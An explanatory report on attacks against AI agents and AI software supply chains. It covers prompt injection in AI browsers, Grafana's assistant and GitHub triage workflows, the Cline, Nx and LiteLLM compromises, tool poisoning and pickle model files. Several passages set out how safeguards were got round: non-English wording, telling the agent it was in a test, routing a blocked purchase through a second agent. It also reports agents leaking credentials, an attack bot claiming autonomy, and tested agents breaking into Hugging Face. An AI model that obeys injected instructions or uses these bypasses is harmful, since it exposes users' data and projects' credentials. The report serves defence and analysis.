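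In August 2026, the security company Zenity demonstrated a prompt injection attack on Atlas, OpenAI's browser, at the Black Hat conference. According to Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning*, the researchers asked the browser's agent to sign up for a newsletter through a link posted on X. The linked page contained hidden instructions to open the user's WhatsApp Web session and send the same message to every contact, and the agent followed them. The message invited each contact to sign up for the newsletter too, so any contact who gave that task to a similar agent would send it to the same page.

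To get this past the safeguards, the researchers exploited filters that covered only English and mixed the hidden instructions with the user's real request so that the two were hard to separate. They also told the agent that it was in a test environment and that the WhatsApp users were fake. WhatsApp had no flaw, and its encryption did not prevent the attack because the agent was using the account as its owner would.

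An injected instruction can do harm without any private data reaching the attacker. In an experiment with a logged-in Amazon account, Atlas added a delivery address and put a tablet in the basket. OpenAI's safeguards stopped it from completing the purchase, so the researchers had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to do it. Rufus completed the order, although no prompt had been injected into it directly. Limiting one agent's actions is therefore not enough if it can ask another agent to act. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* gives a different version, in which Atlas ordered something cheap and Rufus swapped it for an Xbox.

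Zenity's researchers also got Atlas to change a user's private GitHub repositories to public ones. A check on outgoing messages would miss this kind of theft, because the agent doesn't send the data anywhere and the attacker downloads it from the public repositories. In other tests, they got Gemini in Chrome to delete rented servers on Amazon's cloud, and used a calendar invitation to take over a PC through Perplexity's Comet browser.

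All of these were demonstrations by a company that works in this field, and a talk made up of successes can't show how often such attacks fail. The press reports disagree on which browser did best. Gulf News says Atlas had the strongest protections, while SC Media says only Chrome did well. Google fixed everything that Zenity reported to it. The other makers said they couldn't reproduce some of the flaws, already knew of them or didn't consider them worth fixing. OpenAI, which heard from Zenity in January, said it had strengthened Atlas earlier in the year, and it has since announced the browser's retirement.

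*BioShocking Attack Uses Fake Games To Hijack AI Browsers And Leak Data* (Harper, July 2026) reports another way to persuade these agents. The attack presents the agent with a game it can win only by breaking its own safety rules.

### GrafanaGhost, a disputed case

Companies use Grafana to monitor their systems, and it often holds financial figures and customer records as well as technical logs. In April 2026, Noma Security published an attack on Grafana's AI assistant called GrafanaGhost. CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace* explains that the attacker needs no login. Logs record what outsiders send to a system, so an attacker can insert text into them through a specially written web address. When the assistant processes the logged text, it reads an instruction to display an image from the attacker's server. The image's address contains the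 company's data, so requesting the image sends that data to the attacker.

This is the same exfiltration route that EchoLeak used, which Aim had published ten months earlier. Grafana had protections against it, but they failed one after another. The model refused the instruction until Noma's researchers found a keyword that made it treat the request as legitimate. A separate check should have blocked images from outside domains, but it classified an oddly formatted address as safe, and the browser then treated the same address as external.

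Noma says the attack needed no user action. Grafana Labs fixed the image flaw but rejects that claim. Its security chief, Joe McManus, says in SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost* that a user would have had to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after the assistant had warned about them. He also says that the company found no sign of exploitation and that no data leaked from Grafana Cloud.

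GrafanaGhost is best treated as a demonstration of a real flaw whose practical danger is unsettled. Noma and Grafana each have a commercial interest in their own version, and neither report includes an independent test. The patch confirms that the image check was faulty, but not that the whole attack chain ran without a user's help. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that a lot depends on whether a customer has turned on the AI features and restricts outgoing connections.

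### How one injection spreads

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that attacks like these now resemble malware more than isolated tricks. They call them "promptware", meaning inputs that exploit an application's language model to carry out malicious activity. A kill chain is a security analyst's breakdown of an attack into stages, any of which a defender might interrupt. Theirs has seven:

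1. Initial access: the attacker's text enters the context window.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past a rule that would have stopped it. Brodt and colleagues call this jailbreaking, but they include rules in the application's system prompt as well as the model's own content rules.
3. Reconnaissance: the model works out, on the attacker's behalf, which files and tools it can reach.
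4. Persistence: the text survives into later sessions, in a mailbox, a shared document or the assistant's memory.
5. Command and control: the application keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack reaches other agents, applications or people.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they wanted, such as data, money or control of a device.

An attack can skip or combine stages. A request to forward a file, for example, may need no privilege escalation.

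Within a single task, injected text can influence every later step, so some developers have the agent commit to a plan before it reads any outside content. Attackers have responded with conditional instructions, such as telling the model to act when the user next says "thanks". By then the agent is handling a new message, and the planted instruction looks like part of the earlier conversation. Researchers put delayed instructions like these in a calendar invitation and got Google Assistant to operate smart-home devices and spy on the user through Zoom.

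A single injection can give an attacker continuing control if the injected instruction persists. In October 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory that made it repeatedly check a GitHub page for new commands. He could then change what the assistant did without injecting anything again.

An injected instruction can spread between agents when one agent's output becomes another's input. Morris II, which researchers demonstrated in March 2024, was a working version of the email worm that Greshake and colleagues had imagined a year earlier. A hostile message got an email assistant to copy the message into the emails it sent. Each recipient's assistant stored the copy and, when it later retrieved it to help write a reply, passed the message on again. The attacker sends one email, and the number of victims depends on how many people's assistants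 write to each other. Attacks on developers' tools can spread in a similar way through shared code.

### What the kill-chain count includes

Brodt and colleagues applied the seven stages to 36 cases from February 2023 to January 2026. They give three different totals for the cases that reached four or more stages: 21 in the abstract, 15 in the introduction and 22 in a breakdown by year. Counting the individual entries gives 22.

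| Period | Cases | Four or more stages |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 7 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 15 |

The figure of 15 out of 21 is therefore correct only for the latest period. No case reached more than five stages. Only one included reconnaissance, and only two had command and control that ran through prompts.

Brodt and colleagues read the table as evidence that attacks are becoming more elaborate. Some of the increase depends on how they define persistence, which includes an email that sits in a mailbox until an assistant retrieves it. Under this definition, EchoLeak has four stages, although the attacker did nothing to make the email last. Excluding such storage lowers the number of cases with four or more stages from 7 to 5 in 2024 and from 15 to 12 in the latest period. The number still rises between the two periods, but the evidence is a few dozen cases that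 the researchers chose for their prominence.

The count also mixes demonstrations with real attacks. The paper refers to "studies and real-world incidents", and its table doesn't separate them. All 21 of the latest cases, including EchoLeak, come from researchers or security companies describing weaknesses they had found themselves. Rehberger accounts for 12 of the 36, and Ben Nassi, who co-wrote the paper, also co-wrote the work behind another three. So the numbers reflect what a fairly small group of researchers decided to try, as well as what the products allowed.

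Signs of real losses are few. The clearest in the table is from November 2024, when someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into handing over about $47,000 in cryptocurrency, though this was a public contest in which players paid for the chance to try. Another 2024 case involved hidden text in pages that ChatGPT's search tool reads. Its reference mentions a theft of cryptocurrency, but the table records only manipulated output. Outside the table, Brodt and colleagues cite the theft of about $100,000 from a trading bot called AIXBT as an example of what promptware can do. The headline of one of their sources attributes that theft to unauthorised access to the bot's dashboard, which may not have involved prompt injection.

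## How are coding agents and automated build systems hijacked?

A coding agent writes software and runs commands on a computer. An attacker can hijack one by putting an instruction in something it reads, such as a bug report or a source file, so that it runs a command the attacker chose. This is most serious inside a build system, where the command may have access to the credentials that a project uses to publish its software. An attacker who steals those credentials can send code to everyone who installs the next version.

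### From a public issue to a release

Many software projects keep their code on GitHub, a hosting site where anyone with an account can open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). A project's build pipeline automatically tests, packages and publishes the code. On GitHub, projects set up this pipeline as workflows, which start on a timer or after an event such as a new issue. GitHub runs each workflow's jobs on a temporary machine. A release job ends by uploading the program to a registry such as npm, from which developers install JavaScript packages.

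These jobs need credentials, so GitHub gives each one a temporary token for the project's repository, which holds the code and its history. *The nx Supply Chain Attack* (veganmosfet, 2025) points out that until early 2023 this token could change the repository by default, and that older repositories kept that setting. A release job also has access to the project's stored secrets, including the token that lets it publish to npm.

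Attackers could take over an automated build job through text they submitted, even if the job didn't use a model. Nx, a popular build tool, had a workflow that checked the title of each pull request. According to Strumpflohner in *S1ngularity*, the workflow copied the title into a shell command without cleaning it, so a command written in the title would run. As with SQL injection, the fix is to pass the title separately, as a value that the shell doesn't execute.

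That fix doesn't help if a model then reads the title. Maintainers increasingly use agents to sort new issues, label pull requests and summarise long threads. These agents read text that anyone can submit, and their tools run inside a job that may hold credentials. An attacker only needs to find wording that the model will follow, not a programming error.

### PromptPwnd

In December 2025, the security company Aikido published *PromptPwnd*, Daelman's research on workflows of this kind. It describes a test on Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, whose repository used a Gemini model to sort issues. Google's developers had protected the shell from hostile titles, but the workflow still put each issue's title and text into the model's prompt.

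The job held a Gemini key, a Google Cloud access token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. The agent could run only four commands, which let it print text and view, comment on or edit an issue. None of them could contact a server of the attacker's choosing. Aikido's researchers opened an issue about a broken login button. In it, they told the agent to copy the credentials into the issue's text, disguising this as extra project instructions. The agent did so. In a public repository, anyone could then have read the credentials.

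The researchers worked on a private copy with test credentials, so no real secrets leaked. Google fixed the workflow within four days of their report. Aikido says it found the same pattern at at least five unnamed Fortune 500 companies. That figure gives little idea of how common the problem is, because Aikido doesn't say how many companies it checked, and it sells a scanner for such flaws. Daelman says that only some of the workflows had a confirmed route to an attack, and that some of those required the attacker to be a collaborator on the project.

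By default, the GitHub versions of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run only for people who can change the repository. A project might turn this check off so that the agent can answer bug reports the public files as GitHub issues. Aikido found that with the check off, an attacker could almost always get a privileged GitHub token out of Claude Code. This worked even if the workflow didn't paste the issue into the prompt, because the agent could look it up itself. Codex was vulnerable only if the project had also changed a second safety setting.

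Aonan Guan hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through GitHub pull-request titles, issues and comments, according to VibecodedThis in *Researchers Hijacked Claude Code, Gemini CLI, and GitHub Copilot Using GitHub Comments*. All three vendors paid him a reward, but none published an advisory or listed the flaw in the public register, so counts of registered flaws would omit it.

### The Cline incident

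Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers run in their editor or from the command line. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow that started Claude whenever anybody opened an issue. The workflow put the issue's title directly into Claude's prompt. The maintainers had switched off the check on who could trigger the workflow, and they let Claude run any shell command.

The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed this within days. Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, sets out how a single issue could lead to Cline's publishing credentials:

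1. The attacker opens an issue whose title tells Claude to install a helper package before it continues. The package's installation script runs the attacker's code. Claude issues only the install command and has no chance to inspect the script.
2. The attacker's code fills the project's cache with junk. The cache is a store of files that jobs reuse to save time, and jobs on the project's main branch share it. Once it exceeds 10 gigabytes, GitHub deletes the entries that have gone unused longest, and the attacker puts altered files in their place.
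3. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the job that publishes Cline's nightly test version loads the altered files. They run with access to the publishing tokens for npm and for two marketplaces for editor extensions.

The tokens for publishing the test version could also publish the main version, because both marketplaces tie a token to the publisher rather than to a particular extension. On npm, the two versions were the same package.

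The triage job itself had little access. Its GitHub token couldn't change the code, and the only secret directly exposed was a key for Claude, so a reviewer who looked at that workflow alone might have judged the risk small. Khan tested the first step of the attack on a copy of the repository, using Claude Opus 4.5. He says the model ran the command in every attempt, but he doesn't say how many attempts he made.

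Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and followed up several times without getting a useful reply. He published on 9 February, and Cline removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It then began replacing its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), staff had checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page didn't list the exposed one. On 10 February, an anonymous person emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

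On 17 February, somebody used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program itself was unchanged, but a new installation script also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands on the user's computer. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later.

#### Who did it, and when

Archived GitHub records suggest that the Clinejection attack began before Khan disclosed the flaw. In the usual version, given in Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), an unknown person exploited the flaw eight days after the disclosure. But Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, recovered a deleted issue with an injected title, dated 28 January, 12 days before Khan's post. The account that opened it had a name resembling that of GitHub's own automation. Khan had tested his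 attack in a repository that was public at the time, and Bargury thinks the attacker copied it from there.

If so, Khan's blog post didn't cause the theft, although the thief may have gotten the idea from his test repository. Cline had received his report almost four weeks earlier.

The evidence that this issue led to the stolen token is strong but circumstantial. The attacker's scripts are gone, and neither Bargury nor Cline has published a log showing the token leaving the system. Khan noticed odd failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, of the kind a badly made cache entry would cause, and the dates fit. Bargury believes the attacker was looking for flaws to report for a reward, because the same account had just probed a test repository that the software company New Relic had set up for that purpose. The choice of a harmless package also fits this explanation.

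#### How many machines

The figure of 4,000 comes from the security company StepSecurity's *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), which reports approximately 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0. Within weeks, the figure was being reported as 4,000 computers. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), for example, repeats a blog's headline. Downloads can outnumber affected machines because one build server may download a package many times in a day, and scanners and mirror sites download packages without installing them. Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of affected machines is unknown, but it is probably below 4,000.

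Security companies also disagree about the harm. Likhith describes OpenClaw as a lasting foothold for an attacker because it runs a background service with wide access to the computer. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News (2026) that the impact was low because installing the package this way did not install or start that service. Cline says nobody accessed user data and that its editor extensions were unaffected.

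Plate seems right about the actual damage. The danger was in what the attacker could have published with the same token. But unlike a demonstration such as EchoLeak, this was an unauthorised attack on a live project, and it reached the project's users.

### The Nx compromise

The attack on Nx, six months earlier, began without any AI. The attacker put shell commands in the title of a pull request, and Nx's workflow ran them. The commands extracted a GitHub token, which could change the repository because Nx still had the old default setting. The attacker used the token to add a branch containing an altered build script and to start the publishing job on that branch. The script then sent out the npm token.

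On 26 August 2025, the attacker published malicious versions of several Nx packages. Strumpflohner says Nx has about six million weekly installs and that the malicious versions stayed online for four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says they were online for just over five hours.

The malware ran as soon as a developer installed a package. It collected GitHub tokens, npm tokens and other settings with ordinary code. It also checked whether the computer had a command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q. If so, it started the tool with its permission requests switched off and prompted it to list files that might contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. The malware uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

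Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets exposed in this way and that over 2,000 distinct secrets were confirmed as valid. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public.

The AI tools contributed little to the theft. About half of the victims had at least one of them. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and many searches looked only in Nx's own folder. The attackers rewrote the prompt during the attack, and a version that claimed to be part of an authorised security test led to more refusals. Overall, the AI search got data out in fewer than a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files in Wiz's sample contained fewer than 100 valid secrets. Wiz's *The emerging use of malware invoking AI* concludes that the attackers would have done better to write the search code in advance. They could then have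 tested it and avoided refusals.

Kurmi calls this the first documented case of malware using AI command-line tools to search for and steal data. An attacker had used the same method a month earlier, in July 2025, altering Amazon's Q extension for a popular code editor so that it prompted the agent to erase the user's files and cloud resources. The command contained a mistake, and Amazon told Fortune (2025) that the incident had not affected any customer resources.

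#### Why this is workflow abuse

The malware on the Nx victims' computers was already running with the victim's permissions, so it could start the victim's AI tool and enter a prompt where the victim would have typed one. This wasn't an indirect injection, in which a model treats outside content as an instruction. A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would have been just as exposed, because the prompt arrived through the channel for instructions.

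The attack was a form of workflow abuse because it exploited what the tools were allowed to do. It arrived through the software supply chain. It resembles the forged click in Claude for Chrome, where another program also posed as the user. Filters on web pages and emails can't catch this kind of attack. The model can still object to the request itself, as Claude sometimes did, but an approval step that other programs on the computer can't switch off would be more dependable.

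In Cline's triage job, by contrast, the hostile text was an issue title that Claude was supposed to analyse, which made it an indirect injection. The attacker then abused the build workflow to get from the issue to a release.

### Why approved commands and sandboxes have failed

A coding agent on a developer's computer reads source files, documentation and packages that strangers wrote. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on people who ask Claude Code or Codex to check an outside library for security problems. Instructions scattered through the library's source code got the agents to run the attacker's code. The attack worked with models as recent as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in modes that let the agents work without asking the user about each step.

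Approving every command by hand is slow, so most products let the agent run some commands freely, block others, and send the rest to the user or a second model for a decision. Many also use a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a program can reach, whatever command the agent runs.

A flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows the weakness of such lists. Before version 2.3, some commands built into the shell could run without approval even if they weren't on the list, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708 Detail*. These commands can change environment variables, which are settings that other programs read when they start. An injected instruction could make the agent change one of these settings so that a command the user had approved, such as one that lists a project's branches, would run the attacker's code the next time the agent used it. Lisichkin (2026),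 in *The Agent Security Paradox*, says this worked even with an empty list of approved commands.

Cursor checked commands against a list by name, but what a command does also depends on the environment it runs in. Cursor fixed the flaw in version 2.3. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-22708* (2026), CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation as of 14 January 2026.

Google's triage agent could run only four approved commands. This restriction worked as intended, but one of those commands was enough to publish the secrets.

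Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line agent, had a flaw in its sandbox, which was meant to let the agent write files only inside a certain folder. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59532* explains that versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0 could take that folder from a location the model had produced, even one outside the folder where the user had started. The model could therefore change where it was allowed to write, and so, in principle, could an attacker who had injected an instruction. The block on network access still worked. Version 0.39.0 sets the folder based on where the user started the session, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025).

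These were ordinary programming errors, and both companies fixed them without changing the model. The errors show that a sandbox gives little protection if the agent can influence its limits, but they aren't evidence that sandboxes can't work.

### Protecting build systems

The first measure is to keep secrets out of any job an outsider can start. An agent that sorts issues needs to read them and perhaps add a label, and Khan advises against giving it a shell or the ability to edit files. Daelman adds that a workflow should treat whatever the model writes as untrusted code.

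This isn't enough if jobs share storage. Cline's triage job had few secrets, but the attack reached the release job through the cache. Release jobs therefore shouldn't load files that a less trusted job could have written. Cline has removed caching from every workflow that handles publishing credentials. Khan also recommends publishing test versions under a separate identity, so that a stolen test token can't be used to release the main product.

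Read-only tokens would have interrupted the attack on Nx, since the attacker needed write access to add a branch and start the publishing job. Projects created before February 2023 may still give tokens write access by default and need to change the setting themselves. Projects also need to correct a faulty workflow on every branch, because an attacker can choose which branch a pull request targets. After Nx repaired its main branch, GitHub Security Lab found the same faulty workflow on two older branches. An attack through them would have done limited damage, because by then publishing required a second proof of identity.

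Nx now has a person approve each release in this way. But approval works only if there is no other way to publish. Cline told Khan that its production releases already needed a maintainer's approval, but whoever held the npm token could bypass the pipeline.

Both projects have since moved to trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a release from a named workflow that authenticates with a short-lived credential. Publishing therefore no longer requires a long-lived token that could be stolen. Plate advises maintainers to also turn off publishing by token, because old tokens otherwise still work. Trusted publishing doesn't stop an attacker whose code is running in the release job, so the job still needs a human check and clean inputs.

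Trusted publishing can also attach a signed record of where and how a package was built. The malicious Nx and Cline releases both lacked this record, and StepSecurity flagged the Cline release within 14 minutes. People could still install it from npm for the rest of the eight hours, because npm doesn't block packages that lack the record. Developers can protect themselves by waiting a day or two before installing a new version. Likhith says most attacks of this kind are discovered within 24 hours, though StepSecurity sells a tool that enforces such a delay.

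Cline has also changed how it replaces credentials. Its staff now test whether the old credential has stopped working instead of relying on the management page.

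## How are the packages, plug-ins and model files behind AI systems compromised?

Attackers usually compromise the software behind AI systems by stealing a project's publishing credentials and releasing an altered version under its name. The thief in the Cline incident released a version that installed a harmless program. In March 2026, attackers used similarly stolen credentials to add credential-stealing malware to LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI applications depend on. These are ordinary software attacks and don't depend on a model making a mistake. A smaller group of attacks hides instructions in plug-ins and relies on the model to follow them.

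### Why AI components are valuable targets

LiteLLM is a gateway that receives an application's requests to models from different companies and passes each one to the right company. It therefore needs a key for each company's service, and the server it runs on may also hold cloud and database passwords.

A thief can use these keys to run models at the owner's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warns that an intruder with access to a company's AI systems could also use its internal models and tools to find sensitive information and explore the network.

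AI software also tends to install long chains of other packages. An agent framework is installed along with every package it needs, and everything those packages need in turn. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages, that depend directly on LiteLLM. The company assistant's developers might have chosen only the agent framework and never heard of LiteLLM.

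### The LiteLLM compromise

#### The breach at a security vendor

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many organisations run Trivy automatically in their build pipelines, where it may have access to publishing tokens and other secrets.

According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a badly configured GitHub workflow in late February 2026 and stole a privileged token. The workflow ran code from outsiders' pull requests with the project's own permissions. *MegaGame10418* (2026), by BoostSecurity, reports that BoostSecurity's scanner had detected this weakness three months earlier.

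Trivy's maintainers disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced their credentials but missed some. On 19 March, the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. They also altered the Trivy "action", a ready-made step that other projects add to their GitHub workflows.

Most projects select an action's version by its tag, a label that the action's owner can move to different code. The attackers moved 76 of the action's 77 tags to malicious code, though Aqua Security also gives the number as 75. Pipelines that had used the same version for months now ran malware, even though their settings hadn't changed. The malware collected secrets and then ran the normal scan, so the output looked right.

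Aqua Security says it contained the attack in about three hours, but lists the altered action as dangerous until 05:40 UTC the next morning. On 22 March, the attackers used access they had regained to publish two more malicious versions and make some of the company's internal repositories public.

#### The poisoned releases

LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their code for security problems. On 24 March, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the project's release workflow. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) names Trivy as the suspected source of the stolen credentials, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) attributes the attack to a token exposed through Trivy.

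FutureSearch found that the two versions ran their malware in different ways:

- Version 1.82.7, uploaded at 10:39 UTC, contained malware in the gateway module. It ran only if a program loaded that module, so a developer who used LiteLLM's other functions was unaffected.
- Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and included a file ending in .pth, which Python reads every time it starts. Installing a package with pip, the standard installer, starts Python, so installation alone was enough to run the malware. (Some model files also end in .pth, but this wasn't one.)

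Both versions searched for cloud credentials, keys for logging in to other machines, and passwords stored in settings. They encrypted what they found and sent it to servers the attackers controlled.

A bug in the second version exposed the attack. The malware started a new copy of Python, which read the .pth file and started another copy, and so on until the computer ran out of resources. FutureSearch investigated and was the first to report it to PyPI. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that better-written malware could have gone on stealing secrets unnoticed.

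The attackers also tried to suppress the warning. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), hundreds of bots flooded the public GitHub discussion, and someone, probably the attackers, used the project owner's account to close it.

#### Time online and downloads

The widely quoted figure of 47,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM versions is probably too low. FutureSearch counted 46,996 downloads over 46 minutes, which it took to be the whole time the versions were available, and LiteLLM similarly gives about 40 minutes. But PyPI, the package registry, says the first report arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and the versions were exposed for 2 hours 32 minutes in total. It counted more than 119,000 downloads.

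PyPI's figures are better because it received the reports and blocked the downloads itself. They don't contradict FutureSearch's count, which may cover only the first part of the attack.

As with Cline, neither number is a count of the computers that ran the malware, although FutureSearch treats the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 as 23,142 infected environments. But there were certainly victims. Google Threat Intelligence Group says Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled numerous cases linked to this series of attacks.

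### TeamPCP and hackerbot-claw

#### Who TeamPCP is

TeamPCP, a criminal group that Google tracks as UNC6780, claimed responsibility for the attacks on Trivy and LiteLLM. Aqua Security found the group's name in the malware used against Trivy. The company notes that another attacker could have planted the name, but the malware also resembles TeamPCP's earlier tools and targets the same kinds of credentials.

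Each theft gave the group credentials it could use in the next one. Akamai (2026) describes an attack on KICS, a code scanner from the security company Checkmarx, on 23 March, followed by attacks on LiteLLM on 24 March and Telnyx, another Python package, on 27 March. Sophos' *Vect and TeamPCP partner for ransomware campaigns* (2026) traces further attacks through May.

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, TeamPCP made money from the stolen credentials by partnering with ransomware and extortion groups. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (ramimac, 2026), a tracker by Rami McCarthy of Wiz, reports that, for some victims, the attackers tested whether the stolen cloud keys worked, explored the accounts within 24 hours, and then copied code and data. The tracker also lists two alleged TeamPCP members as arrested in August 2026.

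#### What hackerbot-claw did

Hackerbot-claw is a GitHub account that attacked projects' build workflows in late February 2026. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026) describes at least seven targets, including projects from Microsoft and the monitoring company Datadog. The bot looked for workflows that ran outsiders' code or copied text from a pull request into a shell command. In one passage, Sharma says the bot ran its own code in at least four targets, but in another he or she says at least six.

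The account described itself as an autonomous research agent powered by Claude Opus 4.5 and asked for cryptocurrency donations. Datadog reports this description as the attacker's claim. Sharma treats the bot as autonomous, but the build logs he cites record only what ran, not how much a person was directing it. On one popular project, the account made six attempts over 18 hours, changing its method until the last two worked. Either an agent or a person with scripts could have done this.

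#### Whether the two are linked

Trivy was one of hackerbot-claw's targets. Sharma's logs show the bot's code running in a Trivy workflow on 28 February. Nineteen minutes later, someone used a stolen token to post a message in the project, claiming to have revoked that same token. Many people therefore blamed the bot for the breach that led to the LiteLLM compromise.

Another account, MegaGame10418, had attacked Trivy through the same kind of weakness a day before hackerbot-claw did. BoostSecurity recovered the code it used, which was designed to extract secrets from the build machine's memory. It also found that the server set up to collect those secrets last received data about nine minutes after the attack began. A Trivy maintainer said at the time that the audit logs suggested the two accounts likely belonged to the same attacker.

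ramimac rejects that view. The tracker attributes the token theft to MegaGame10418 and quotes Aqua Security's later review, which found that hackerbot-claw behaved differently and identified its software differently. The later finding deserves more weight because it had the benefit of a fuller investigation. It isn't conclusive, since one person can use two tools, and a program can identify itself however its author likes.

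The evidence linking the February theft to TeamPCP is also incomplete. On 20 March, *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reported that the way the attackers had regained access to Trivy was still under investigation. Aqua Security has since attributed the renewed access to credentials left over from the first breach. TeamPCP may have stolen those credentials itself or obtained them from whoever did. The evidence doesn't tie hackerbot-claw to TeamPCP, and the bot's role in the LiteLLM compromise remains unproven.

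### The Mastra packages

Developers install Mastra, a JavaScript framework for building agents, from npm. In August 2026, the security company CrowdStrike (2026) announced that a group it calls STARDUST CHOLLIMA, which it links to North Korea, had used a malicious npm package to compromise Mastra.

CrowdStrike's announcement refers first to 131 "trusted AI framework packages" and later to 131 "trusted Mastra AI frameworks". The first description is almost certainly right, because Mastra is one framework divided into many packages. According to the later passage, the attackers inserted a single malicious package into all 131. The number therefore seems to count the legitimate packages that the attackers altered, and it does not show how many companies or computers were affected.

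A high package count may also reflect a single break-in. If one stolen credential can publish everything a project owns, an attacker can alter a hundred packages almost as easily as one. The announcement doesn't explain how the attackers got into Mastra, how long the packages were available, why CrowdStrike attributes the attack to this group or how much harm it did.

### Plug-ins that carry instructions

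The attacks on LiteLLM and Mastra would have worked just as well on packages that had nothing to do with AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that attackers in early 2026 relied on established supply-chain tactics and had no breakthrough method for getting past the security of leading models.

Plug-ins create a further possibility, because the model reads text that comes with them.

#### Tool descriptions

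An MCP server gives an application a list of its tools, with a description of what each one does. The application puts these descriptions in the context window so that the model can use them to select a tool. In tool poisoning, the attacker hides an instruction in one of these descriptions.

Suppose the company adds a currency converter from an outside MCP server to its assistant. The tool's description contains instructions for converting an amount, but also for looking up a supplier's bank details and including them in the request. An employee who asks for a conversion may see only the tool's name and the answer, while the server receives the bank details in what looks like a normal tool call.

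A poisoned tool can affect the model even if the model never uses it, because the tool's description is in the context window from the start. The description can contain an instruction to misuse a different tool, such as email. The server's owner can also show a harmless description when the company approves the tool and change it later. An application can guard against this by recording the approved description and asking for approval again if the text changes, but this doesn't catch an instruction that nobody noticed in the original description.

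Hackerbot-claw tried a closely related attack on a real project. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads a project's standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md. According to Sharma, the bot submitted a pull request that replaced this file with instructions to alter the project's front page, save the change and post a false approval. The project's review workflow loaded the bot's version of the file and gave it to Claude as trusted instructions.

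Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack and warned the maintainers, and did so again when the bot disguised the instructions as review guidelines. The workflow also allowed Claude only to view pull requests and issues and comment on pull requests, so it couldn't have changed the front page even if it had followed the instructions. It could still have posted the false approval, which needed only a comment, so stopping that part of the attack depended on the model.

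#### Skills

A skill is an add-on that teaches an agent a new task, usually through written instructions and sometimes with code. A malicious skill's instructions can mislead the model, and its code can steal data like any other malware.

OpenClaw, the agent that the Cline attacker installed on developers' computers, has a public marketplace called ClawHub for skills. In early February 2026, researchers at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported malicious packages posing as OpenClaw skills. Google Threat Intelligence Group says the packages contained hidden routines that ran unauthorised code and commands on the user's computer. Such a skill can use OpenClaw's wide access to download more malware or search for files to steal.

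A legitimate skill that handles passwords carelessly can also expose them to a prompt injection or to another skill. A count of "risky" skills that includes such mistakes will therefore be higher than a count of deliberate attacks. Google Threat Intelligence Group confirms that malicious skills were in circulation but gives neither count, so its account doesn't show how common they were.

ClawHub now has VirusTotal scan each skill automatically, then approves, flags or blocks it based on the result. The scan looks for unsafe instructions as well as harmful code. Instructions are harder to judge, because a request to read a folder and send a summary might be the skill's purpose or a way to steal the folder's contents.

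### Model files that run code

A model file mainly stores the model's weights, which are numbers, but some formats can also contain code. Python's pickle format is the best-known example. It saves an object as a series of steps for rebuilding it, and those steps can include function calls. An attacker can add a step that runs a command as soon as somebody loads the file.

A harmful step in a pickle file runs when the file is loaded, before the model has processed a prompt. The model can then work as advertised, so testing its answers wouldn't reveal the attack. Deleting the step would make the file safe to load, but it wouldn't remove a backdoor in the model's weights.

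The safest response is to use a format that can't hold executable code. Safetensors, a common alternative to pickle, stores only the model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. If a project has to use pickle, its developers should treat loading a model from an unknown source like running an untrusted program.

Companies also have to trust the sites from which they download models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a major public host of model files.

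### Flaws in workflow builders

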